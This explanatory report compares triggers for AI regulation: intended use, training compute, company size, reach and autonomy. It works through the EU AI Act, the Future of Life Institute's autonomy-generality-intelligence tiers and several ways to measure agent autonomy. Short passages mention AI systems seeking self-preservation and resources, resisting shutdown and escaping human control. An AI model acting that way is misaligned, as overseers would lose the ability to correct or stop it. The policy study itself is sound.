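# What should trigger AI regulation: autonomy, use, computing power, company size or reach

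## What sets off a duty in AI law

Most laws on artificial intelligence sort models, systems or companies into tiers, each with its own duties. A trigger is the fact that places something in a tier. Legislators have chosen different triggers, including a system's intended use, the computing power used to train a model and the revenue of the company behind it. The same product can therefore face strict duties under one rule and none under another.

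*Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from recruitment, a system that the job site Indeed runs to find candidates for employers. A language model turns an employer's requirements into search queries, which retrieve thousands of people. Another model, a version of Qwen3-8B that Indeed trained further for the task, scores each person between 1 and 5, and the top scorers go on to a final ranking. When two people deserved neighboring grades, the model put them in the right order only about 61 to 64 percent of the time.

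If a company builds a recruiting agent on a model the size of Qwen3-8B to find and score candidates, write to them and book interviews, and sells it in the European Union, the agent falls under employment, which the EU AI Act lists among its high-risk areas. Once the high-risk rules apply, such a system must pass a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements), allow for human oversight and come with extensive technical documentation before it reaches the market, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026). Laws that sort by computing power impose no comparable requirements on it, because their upper tiers begin at 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in several US states. Training Qwen3-8B took roughly a sixth of the lower figure.

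### Models, systems and computing power

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer feeds the model data and adjusts the numbers until the output improves. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use "model" for the weights and the source code, and "system" for everything beyond them, such as the interface and the calls to other models. They add that there is no agreed line between the two. In the Indeed case, Qwen3-8B is a model, and the whole pipeline of search, scoring and ranking is a system.

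An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, with limited human involvement. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permission to act. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) use the term "recruiting agent" only for a system that keeps track of a case, gathers information through tools and adapts its next step to what it finds. They call an agent action-capable only if it can also change something in an outside system or start consequential communication. Their review sorts permissions into four levels: observe, recommend, prepare and execute. Because the scaffold sets the level, the same 8-billion-parameter model could work at any of the four, and a rule that depends only on facts about the model treats them all alike.

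Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one calculation with decimal numbers. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100 processor, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second and so can reach about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

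A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and the result by six. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen3 models trained on more than 30 trillion tokens and then on about 5 trillion of higher quality. For a model with 8 billion parameters this gives

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

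or the work of some 9,000 A100 chips running at full speed for a week. That is more than the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission takes as a sign of a general-purpose model, which brings lighter duties for the model's developer, but it reaches no upper tier. Indeed's additional training hardly changes the sum. It used 200,000 examples, and even if each had filled the 16,384 tokens that the deployed model can read at once, a single pass would have added about a ten-thousandth.

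### The parts of a tiered rule

A tiered rule has four parts: the trigger, the thing regulated, the moment of classification and the duty that follows. The table shows two rules from the EU AI Act in this form, based on summaries by Levy and Perl and by Heim and Koessler.

| Part | Rule based on use | Rule based on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The system is for recruitment | Training took more than 10^25 FLOP |
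| Thing regulated | A system | A model |
| Moment of classification | Before sale | Before or during training |
| Duty | Conformity assessment, human oversight, documentation | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |

Rules also differ in who bears the duty. It can fall on the developer, who builds the model or system (called the "provider" in the EU Act), or on the deployer, who uses it, such as an employer hiring staff.

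Many triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state on how to regulate the most capable models, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. Thresholds are also common outside AI. US law treats banks with at least $250 billion in assets as systemically important, and exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping. Other triggers are categories, such as "intended for recruitment", and someone has to judge whether a product belongs in them.

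The timing of classification limits what a law can require. Developers can estimate training compute while they are still budgeting for a model, but they can test its abilities only after training and count its users only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that a law can hardly require particular handling of training data from a developer who learns only after release that the law applies. Classifying a system before release, however, assumes that people can assess its risk at that point. Levy and Perl doubt this, citing tests in which small changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent.

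### Why a trigger is only a proxy

These laws are meant to reduce harm, but most duties begin before any harm has happened. The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines give a specific method for calculating it. Legislators therefore rely on facts that tend to accompany risk and are easier to establish.

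Training compute is an indirect measure of risk. Heim and Koessler connect the two through three correlations: more compute goes with lower training error, lower error with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy." *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view and concludes that a compute threshold should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. A system's purpose is also a proxy for risk. "Recruitment" covers both a tool that ranks applicants and one that only schedules interviews, although the ranking tool poses a much greater risk to applicants.

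A trigger that serves as a proxy for risk can be over-inclusive, imposing duties on things that pose little of the relevant risk, or under-inclusive, leaving out things that pose a good deal of it. Moving a threshold reduces one problem but worsens the other. Raising a compute threshold, for example, exempts more harmless models but also more dangerous ones. Some triggers have both problems at once. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that a threshold based on a company's general size could miss a developer like DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built influential models with a small organization, while covering huge firms from other industries that are only trying AI out.

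Both terms make sense only in relation to a particular harm. If the concern is unfair hiring, a compute threshold is badly under-inclusive, as the recruiting agent shows. Heim and Koessler would not see this as a flaw, because they recommend compute thresholds for finding general-purpose models that may cause large-scale harm to society. They argue that discrimination in hiring also needs rules for specific applications, where the type of use should trigger the duty and compute thresholds will usually make no sense.

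### Judging a trigger

The most important quality of a trigger is how closely it tracks risk, but triggers that track risk well are often hard to measure. Heim and Koessler observe that the better proxies, such as tests of what a model can do, are much harder to measure than compute. They propose matching the duty to the quality of the evidence, so that a crude trigger sets off only light and provisional duties, while burdensome or final ones require a precise trigger.

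Triggers also differ in who can measure them. The *LinkedIn Talent Agents* page of the AI Agent Index, a public database of agents, draws on LinkedIn's own statements to establish that the company's recruiting agent handles job postings, search filters, messages to candidates and interview schedules. It lists the underlying model as unclear, though probably an OpenAI model. An outsider can therefore apply a use-based trigger to this product, but would need information from LinkedIn or its supplier to apply a compute-based one. Self-reporting has a poor record. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points to an earlier New York rule on hiring software, under which companies decided for themselves whether the rule applied to them, and warns that such an arrangement can lead to widespread non-compliance.

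It matters whether a trigger can be measured early, because some precautions are useless if they come late. Security against theft of a model's weights, for example, has to be in place during training, and computing power is one of the few quantities a developer knows by then.

The sources differ most on how well each trigger resists gaming. Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas a developer can adjust a score on a particular benchmark without losing much. This holds better for general ability than for a single task. *LANTERN* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how LinkedIn built models that tell job seekers how well they match a vacancy. A large model such as GPT-4o wrote sample assessments, experts kept the good ones, and an in-house model learned from these. LinkedIn then used that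 model to train much smaller ones, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, to write the explanations, a process called distillation. LinkedIn wanted speed and lower cost, but a firm trying to stay under a compute threshold could use the same method, and it is not obvious how much of the large model's compute should count toward the small one.

Companies can game use-based triggers in a different way. The EU Act lets providers in a listed high-risk area avoid the high-risk tier by concluding that their own system poses no significant risk. Companies are likely to abuse this by choosing the assessment method that yields the lower classification, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking."

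Durability, finally, is how well a trigger keeps its meaning as technology changes. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only the computation used in the main training run, partly because later training usually added around 1 percent. Developers have since begun to train "reasoning" models, which depend on large-scale training after the main run. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that thresholds set before this change would have missed such models even though they were plainly at the frontier, and proposes regulating the company instead of the model. Falling prices also bring a fixed threshold within reach of ever smaller firms. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at about $70 million and report that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. *The California Report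 on Frontier AI Policy* therefore calls for mechanisms that can both update the number and replace the metric altogether.

### Combining triggers

Since no single fact has all these qualities, many laws use several. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI developers, 10 have trained a model above a compute threshold, 20 have revenue above a set sum, and six meet both conditions. A law that requires both facts (AND) covers those six developers, while a law that requires only one of them (OR) covers 10 + 20 − 6 = 24. Adding a condition with AND can only shrink the group, and adding one with OR can only enlarge it. Requiring both facts exempts the 14 large firms without a powerful model, but it also exempts the four small firms that have one.

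The upper tiers in California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold. In the EU, exceeding a compute threshold creates a presumption that a general-purpose model belongs in the upper tier, but the Commission may also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models below the threshold.

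A rule can also depend on how many conditions a system meets. For example, it might apply to any system that meets at least two of three, which is stricter than requiring any one of them (OR) and looser than requiring all three (AND). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed tiers based largely on such a count. A two-axis grid instead assigns a tier to each pairing of two facts, so the weight of one depends on the other. Regulators of medical software use this kind of grid. Software that only informs a doctor needs little scrutiny for a minor ailment and more for an emergency.

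In the last arrangement, an easily measured trigger serves as a first filter, and a closer assessment follows for whatever it flags. US environmental regulators, for example, check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they study a site in depth. Heim and Koessler recommend the same approach for AI, with compute as the filter and capability tests to determine which safeguards a model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* agrees that compute, if used at all, may work best in this role. The approach saves effort, but the later assessment cannot correct the filter's omissions because it covers only the models that the filter flags.

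### The five triggers

Use is the purpose a provider offers a system for, such as recruitment. Computing power is the number of operations used to train a model. Company size is usually measured by annual revenue, and is a proxy for both a developer's power and its resources to comply. Reach is the number of people or businesses that use a model or service. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human direction or approval. Lawmakers can base a test for it on what the system can do, how the developer designed it or how the deployer runs it.

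*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes thresholds based on the developer and on the model's cost, properties and impact. Company size falls under the developer category, computing power falls under cost, and reach and use fall under impact. Autonomy does not clearly fit any category, because it depends on the scaffold and permissions around a model as much as on the model itself.

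## Risk tiers that count autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes sorting AI systems by their abilities instead of their purpose or their developer's size. It has five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4, which the institute compares to the five-tier US classification of drugs. Anthony Aguirre published a slightly different version a month later in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre, a physics professor affiliated with the institute, describes the essay as his own opinion, though compatible with the institute's position.

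Both versions place a system in a tier in four steps:

1. Judge whether the system is strong in autonomy, in generality and in intelligence.
2. Count the strong properties.
3. Read off the tier. A count of 0 means RT-0, and a count of 3 means RT-3.
4. Check computing power. A system goes to RT-4 if its training took more than 10^27 FLOP, or if it uses more than 10^20 FLOP per second when it runs.

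The result depends on the meaning of "strong", which the institute defines as follows.

| Property | Strong if the system | Examples | Non-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight or intervention | Self-driving cars, robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | has a wide scope, performs tasks outside its specific training and has a significant ability to learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
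| Intelligence | matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

The institute places AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, in RT-1 because it is neither general nor autonomous, although it outperforms any human at its task. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, is also in RT-1 because, although it could attempt a great variety of tasks, it reasoned poorly and made many errors. OpenAI's o3, then new, is in RT-2 because it was as general as GPT-3 and could answer science questions at PhD level.

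Other systems are harder to place. A self-driving car is strong in autonomy and weak in generality, but neither version lists it under intelligence. If it drives as well as a skilled human, it has two strong properties and moves up to RT-2. The intelligence test is also easier for narrow systems to pass than for general ones. A chess program on a phone passes because it matches experts at its only task, which puts it in RT-1 with AlphaFold. GPT-4 fails, although Aguirre says it matches or exceeds typical human performance on bar exams and university entrance tests.

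### Duties in the two versions

The duties at the training stage are the same in both versions. Those at deployment differ from RT-1 to RT-3.

| Tier | Training (both versions) | Deployment, Future of Life Institute | Deployment, Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None | None | None |
| RT-1 | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including red-teaming | Depends on risk and use; potentially a safety case |
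| RT-2 | Registration with the national authority | Authorities approve a company assessment that bounds the risk of major harm | Safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits with red-teaming |
| RT-3 | Authority approves a safety and security plan in advance | Authorities certify formal verification that the system meets required specifications | Safety case that guarantees a bound on the risk and meets required specifications |
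| RT-4 | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures, either from outside (black-box) or with access to its internal workings (white-box). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

The institute would have national authorities audit every system at RT-1, which, read literally, includes the chess program. Aguirre lets the duty vary with "risk and use", so the system's purpose matters again, even though the count of autonomy, generality and intelligence leaves it out.

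RT-2 is modeled on the nuclear industry. The institute notes that a US nuclear plant may operate only if government-appointed experts approve a study that puts the yearly risk of a meltdown below one in a million. It is doubtful that AI developers can produce comparable figures. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, favors quantitative estimates where modeling is possible, but warns that the error bars for some AI risks are unacceptably large and recommends scenario-based analysis for those. An RT-2 developer could not credibly supply the bound that both versions require for such risks.

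The largest difference is at RT-3, where the institute requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification. The proof would have to show, among other things, that the system will never resist being turned off. Aguirre also hopes for such proofs, but writes that they currently work only for quite short programs and simple properties. At RT-3 he asks for a safety case instead, though he adds alignment with human values to the specifications and attaches strict liability and licensing to systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. With present methods, the institute's version would amount to a ban on deploying any RT-3 system built as a large neural network. The institute expects people to get around this by having AI write verifiable code and deploying that code in place of the network.

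Under both versions, a developer would also have to predict the count, because the training duties at RT-2 and RT-3 apply before the developer can test the system's abilities.

### Autonomy that someone could add

The two versions also define autonomy differently. For the institute, autonomy is strong if a system can perform many-step tasks without significant oversight. Aguirre adds systems that "can easily be made to perform" them. Both tests concern what a system can do, regardless of how a deployer uses it. For example, a company might sell a recruiting agent that needs a manager's approval before it contacts anyone, but let the customer switch the approval step off. The agent as sold could pass as weak in autonomy under the institute's test, but it is strong under Aguirre's.

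Those few words could decide a language model's tier. Aguirre notes that developers can turn such models into agents with scaffolds, which he calls "wrappers". The institute considers o3 already strong in generality and intelligence. If a scaffold easily makes it autonomous, it has all three properties and moves from RT-2 to RT-3, where its developer would have needed approval before training. But Aguirre does not define "easily", and he still lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy.

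Even under the institute's narrower test, few agents could fall below RT-3 once the model inside them is general and expert. Both texts mention Deep Research, an OpenAI product that Aguirre describes as autonomously performing general research, but neither assigns it a tier.

### The argument for the triple intersection

Both versions rest on the claim that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, which Aguirre calls the triple intersection. His working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system strong in all three, though the term more commonly means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

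Generality makes a system less predictable. A chess program may make moves that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. Aguirre argues that people cannot predict which fields a general model will work in or what kinds of things it will do. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and the model acquired abilities that its developers had neither intended nor predicted.

When a system only provides information, a person decides what to do with it and has a chance to notice an error. An autonomous system acts with less outside input, so unpredictable behavior can take effect before anyone checks it. Aguirre also expects autonomous systems to be less predictable.

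Intelligence determines how much an AI system's actions achieve. A weak assistant that acts on its own in many fields may cause trouble, but Aguirre considers it manageable. An expert assistant could carry out complex plans that people would struggle to stop.

The institute argues that a machine with autonomy, generality and intelligence could replace people, both at work and more broadly, because only humans currently have all three. Such a machine would also have advantages that no person has, since its operators could copy it and run it faster, and it might improve itself. The institute adds that the machine would by default seek to preserve itself and acquire resources, so people could lose control of it.

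The final premise is that removing any one of the three properties makes a system easier to control. A passive system depends on a person to act, a narrow one stays within its field, and a weak one can do less. Strict rules for systems that combine all three would therefore push companies toward what both texts call "Tool AI", meaning systems that people can reliably control.

This last premise is the weakest, because the missing property may be easy to add back. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that greatly increasing any one property tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with deliberately limited planning ability, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

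The argument about the overlap also supports only part of the tier system. The tiers rise one step for each strong property, but the argument applies only to systems in which autonomy, generality and intelligence are all strong. Taken alone, it would justify one strict tier for AGI and no distinction between RT-0, RT-1 and RT-2. For the lower steps, the institute relies on a separate claim that systems with two strong properties can do significantly more harm than systems with one. That claim is plausible for many systems, but the institute gives no evidence for it.

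### Computing power as a backstop

Aguirre separates AI development that governments should prohibit from development they should manage. A prohibition needs a precise definition and a practical way to enforce it. Computing power offers both, since regulators can count operations and only a handful of companies make the specialized chips. He therefore uses the compute cap to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in every field, and uses autonomy, generality and intelligence, which are harder to define precisely, to manage everything below it.

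Like Heim and Koessler, Aguirre regards compute as a crude proxy, a "somewhat blunt tool", and does not rely on it alone. Unless the cap were quite low, developers could build a disruptive AGI without reaching it. Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter, whereas Aguirre's cap is a ceiling that applies however many of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has. A weather model that exceeded the cap would be illegal even if it were narrow and passive.

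The training cap is ten times the compute threshold in the US state laws. When Aguirre proposed it in March 2025, no system had been trained with that much compute. The cap on running speed corresponds to roughly 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, scaling up from his estimate for a smaller cluster. He estimates that processing text as fast as a human takes 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times less than the cap. Reasoning models can need far more. He estimates that o3 would have had to run at around 10^20 FLOP per second to solve the puzzles of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, as quickly as a competent person.

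Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* also cover distillation by counting the larger model's training compute toward that of the small model trained on its data. Compute used for fine-tuning and data preparation counts as well, but compute used for discarded trial models does not.

Better algorithms would still weaken the cap. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems improved at that rate, developers could match a 10^27 FLOP model five years later with about 10^25 FLOP, because 2.5^5 is roughly 98. Aguirre accepts that a fixed limit would then soon stop being useful, and would let an international agency lower it.

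### Equal weights and sharp lines

Three yes-or-no properties can combine in eight ways, and counting the strong ones sorts these combinations into four tiers. The two middle tiers each contain three combinations, because the count ignores which properties are strong. RT-2, the tier for two strong properties, covers an expert model that only answers questions, an expert drone with a single job, and a clumsy assistant that acts on its own in many fields. All three face the same duties, although they could fail in very different ways.

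The argument for the triple intersection does not require the three properties to have equal weight, and some of Aguirre's later work suggests that they do not. His paper *Control Inversion* warns that AI will increasingly absorb power instead of granting it as it becomes "more intelligent, general, and especially autonomous". If autonomy matters most for control, the drone and the assistant should perhaps rank above the model that only answers questions. Equal weights keep the rule simple, however, and a regulator would find it hard to defend any particular set of unequal weights.

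Another weakness is that all three properties are matters of degree. Aguirre himself describes independence of action as a spectrum, from passive tools to autonomous agents. A regulator might, for example, score each property from 0 to 10 and treat 7 as strong, but neither version has such a scale.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Strong properties | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
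| A | 0 | 7 | 7 | 2 | RT-2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | RT-0 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | RT-3 |

System B has no duties, although it is much closer to the triple intersection than A, which needs a full assessment. This contradicts the institute's own rule of thumb that risk falls with distance from the center of the overlap. One more point on each property would also move B from the lowest tier past RT-1 and RT-2 to C's tier. Every threshold treats similar cases differently, but here three thresholds add up, and improvements in a model often raise all three properties together.

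The test also gives the same intelligence rating, "strong", to a system that matches human experts and one that far exceeds them. Only the compute cap can separate the two, and only if the better system took more computation.

### The virology exception

A model that only answers questions about virology, but does so as well as a leading specialist, has one strong property, so it belongs in RT-1 with AlphaFold and the chess program. Neither version imposes any duty on the developer during training, not even registration or protection of the weights.

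Aguirre concedes the problem in a footnote, where he writes that some especially risky uses should trigger more scrutiny and that an expert virology system "should probably go in a higher tier" even if it is narrow and passive. He notes that a former US executive order on AI partly worked this way for biological capabilities. The institute's text contains no such exception, though its RT-1 audits would at least let national authorities test the model before release.

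The example shows where the argument for the triple intersection stops applying. A lack of autonomy makes a system safer if the danger is that it acts against people's wishes. But narrowness and lack of autonomy offer little protection against misuse, because a person can supply whatever the system lacks. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon can do the planning and the laboratory work, and needs only expertise from the model.

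With Aguirre's exception, the tier no longer depends only on the count. A regulator would count the strong properties to set a minimum tier, then raise it if the system worked in a dangerous field. Someone would have to decide which fields are dangerous, how far each one raises the tier, and whether to assign a system to a field by its stated purpose or its tested ability. The last question matters for general models, which may know as much virology as a specialist system even though nobody built them for it.

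The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) show what such a list might contain. They call for a moratorium on systems that could escape human control and a ban on models capable of superhuman persuasion. They also propose export controls on models that could enable catastrophic cyberattacks or help terrorists develop biological weapons, with a federal standards agency deciding exactly which models are covered. Each of these triggers is a specific danger, and a model could pose some of them while being strong in only one of autonomy, generality or intelligence.

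Three years earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2022) had raised the opposite objection to a framework for classifying AI at the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The institute said the framework suited narrow AI and could classify a high-risk AGI as low risk, so it asked for criteria on generality. The 2025 tiers meet that objection, but without Aguirre's exception they underrate dangerous narrow systems.

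AIGI recommends classifying systems by assessed risk at defined points throughout their lifecycle. This could put the virology model in a high tier because of the harm it makes possible, whatever its other properties, but the tier would be only as accurate as the risk estimate. Aguirre has kept the tiers based on counting autonomy, generality and intelligence. In late June 2026, the essay's website still had the original tiers and definitions, with no separate entry for dangerous fields.

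## How autonomy and generality can be measured

The Future of Life Institute's tiers require a regulator to decide whether a system is strong in autonomy, so the regulator must first choose among three meanings of the word. Autonomy can refer to a system's capability (what it could do without help), its design (what its developer lets it do before a person has to step in) or its actual use (how closely people supervise it in a given session).

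A single coding agent can rank differently on capability, designed autonomy and autonomy in use. Suppose its model has an even chance of finishing a programming task that takes an expert four hours, but the developer makes the agent ask for approval before it runs any command. Its capability is high, but its designed autonomy is low. If a programmer reads every command before approving it, the agent's autonomy in use is low too. If another programmer using the same product approves 200 commands in an afternoon without reading them, the agent in effect works alone, so its autonomy in use is high.

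A weak system can also be highly autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that runs continuously in the background without supervision, but whose only tool is a calculator. The paper calls this high autonomy and low agency, because the agent can do so little.

### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. Their scale has five levels, each named after the role the developer leaves to the user.

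| Level | User's role | Division of work | Control the user must have | Examples from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | User plans, agent helps on request | Planning, and starting or approving each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Taking over the agent's work at any point | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Agent does most of the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Giving detailed feedback | GitHub Copilot Agent |
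| L4 | Approver | Agent involves the user only when it is stuck or an action is consequential | Approving or refusing | Devin, SWE Agent |
| L5 | Observer | Agent does everything | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

L3 and L4 agents differ in the kind of question they ask the user. When writing a report, an L3 agent asks what the user wants from it, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

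The coding agent described above is hard to place on the scale. Approval before every action is a feature of L1, but an agent that does all the planning and only needs a yes or no looks more like L4. The scale combines who plans and who approves, which can vary independently. Two assessors could therefore disagree about the same product, and Feng and colleagues do not report testing whether they would.

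"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government agency, a company or a nonprofit such as METR, which tests advanced AI models. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. A certificate would apply only to one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment, so a developer who gave the agent a new database tool would have to renew it.

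To find the level, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation":

1. The assessor sets a pass mark and runs the agent on test tasks with no user. If it passes, it is at L5.
2. If it fails, a standby user starts to approve and refuse actions, as at L4. If that is not enough, the user also gives advice, as at L3, and so on down the scale.
3. The agent's level is the one with the least user involvement at which it passes.

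The level this procedure assigns depends on the agent's model and the pass mark as well as the agent's design. Two agents with identical rules for consulting the user could get different levels because one has a better model and needs less help. A higher pass mark means that an agent needs more help and so gets a lower level, which gives developers a reason to ask for difficult tests.

A certificate would also be a poor measure of how much harm an agent can do. Feng and colleagues conclude that an L5 agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval.

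The levels are already in use without certificates. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives companies a method for rating the agents they build for themselves. The company selects the level it thinks fits. L5 puts an agent in the highest of three risk tiers, while L3 and L4 only raise a borderline case from low to medium. Self-rating is quick and requires no outside access, but a law that worked the same way would let companies choose their own legal duties by selecting the level.

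### Inspecting the code

An assessor can also measure an agent's autonomy by reading its scaffold, without running the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, scoring five attributes. Two of these, actions and environment, determine an agent's impact, and the other three determine how well people can oversee it.

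| Attribute | Least autonomy | Middle | Most autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing | A container that shields the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a maximum length | No set end |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user |
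| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Several of these attributes each correspond to a single setting. To assess human involvement, for example, the inspector looks for the parameter "human_input_mode", which a developer can set to "always", "terminate" or "never".

Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight applications got the highest score for actions, and seven got the highest for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user. The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.64 overall and 0.67 for orchestration, but only 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes it hard to tell from the code what an agent can do. This is a serious weakness for a legal trigger,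 since an agent's possible actions largely determine the damage it could cause.

An agent's settings can also be a misleading measure of its autonomy. An agent set to "always" ask for the user's input may continue without it after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. Another agent may always consult the user but direct many sub-agents that never do.

Code inspection would still suit a regulator in some ways, because it is cheap and possible before release, and anyone can do it for open-source agents. The developer of a closed product would have to hand over the code. However, a developer can change the result by editing one word, from "always" to "never". Some of the ten applications are platforms on which customers build their own agents, so no single score describes them. A regulator would have to inspect each customer's version or score the platform by the most autonomous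 agent it allows.

### Supervision in actual use

An assessor needs usage records to see what happens in a session, because autonomy levels and code scores do not show it. These records can show, for example, how long the agent ran between a person's inputs and how often the person refused an action. They exist only after release, and usually only the developer or deployer holds them.

Even complete records don't show whether a user read a command before clicking "approve", and Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals as an unsolved problem for L4 agents. Supervision also varies by user and by day. A regulator could use such records to check whether oversight works in practice, but they are a poor basis for a tier that has to apply before the product goes on sale.

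### Profiles with several dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. Efficacy is an agent's power to affect its surroundings. It depends on how much the agent can change and on whether it acts in a simulation, through people or directly in the physical world. Goal complexity rises as an agent becomes able to break a goal into many parts and balance them. They applied the scales to four systems, some of them now old:

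| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a computer. A rule based on autonomy alone would treat them alike. The profile distinguishes them and, unlike a count of strong properties, shows in which properties they differ.

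The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments, and others might reach different ones. The researchers gave AlphaGo a 3 for autonomy because it plays without help, but people have to start and end the games and deal with technical problems. Level 4 is for systems that can perform all tasks independently in certain circumstances, which arguably describes AlphaGo during a game.

The autonomy scale also mixes capability with design. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction, but level 2 requires the person in charge to be ready to take control at any time. A developer or user can impose that requirement on a very capable system. A regulator adopting the scale would have to say whether it meant capability or design.

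An agent's profile changes whenever someone adds tools, memory or better reasoning to the same model, or builds it into a service with hundreds of millions of users. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent and when an assessor should revise its profile. Lawmakers would need to answer these questions, for example by listing the changes that require a new assessment.

### METR's time horizon

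The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of the tasks an agent can finish in terms of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four main steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For others it relies on estimates.
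2. METR connects the model to a scaffold and runs it six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, or 80 percent for a stricter standard.

With task length on a logarithmic scale, a curve of this kind has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which (t/h)^b equals 1/4. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, that is four hours, so the choice of percentage can matter as much as the choice of model. An employer who wants dependable work would look at the 80% figure. For an attack that someone can attempt many times, even 50 percent may be too strict a standard.

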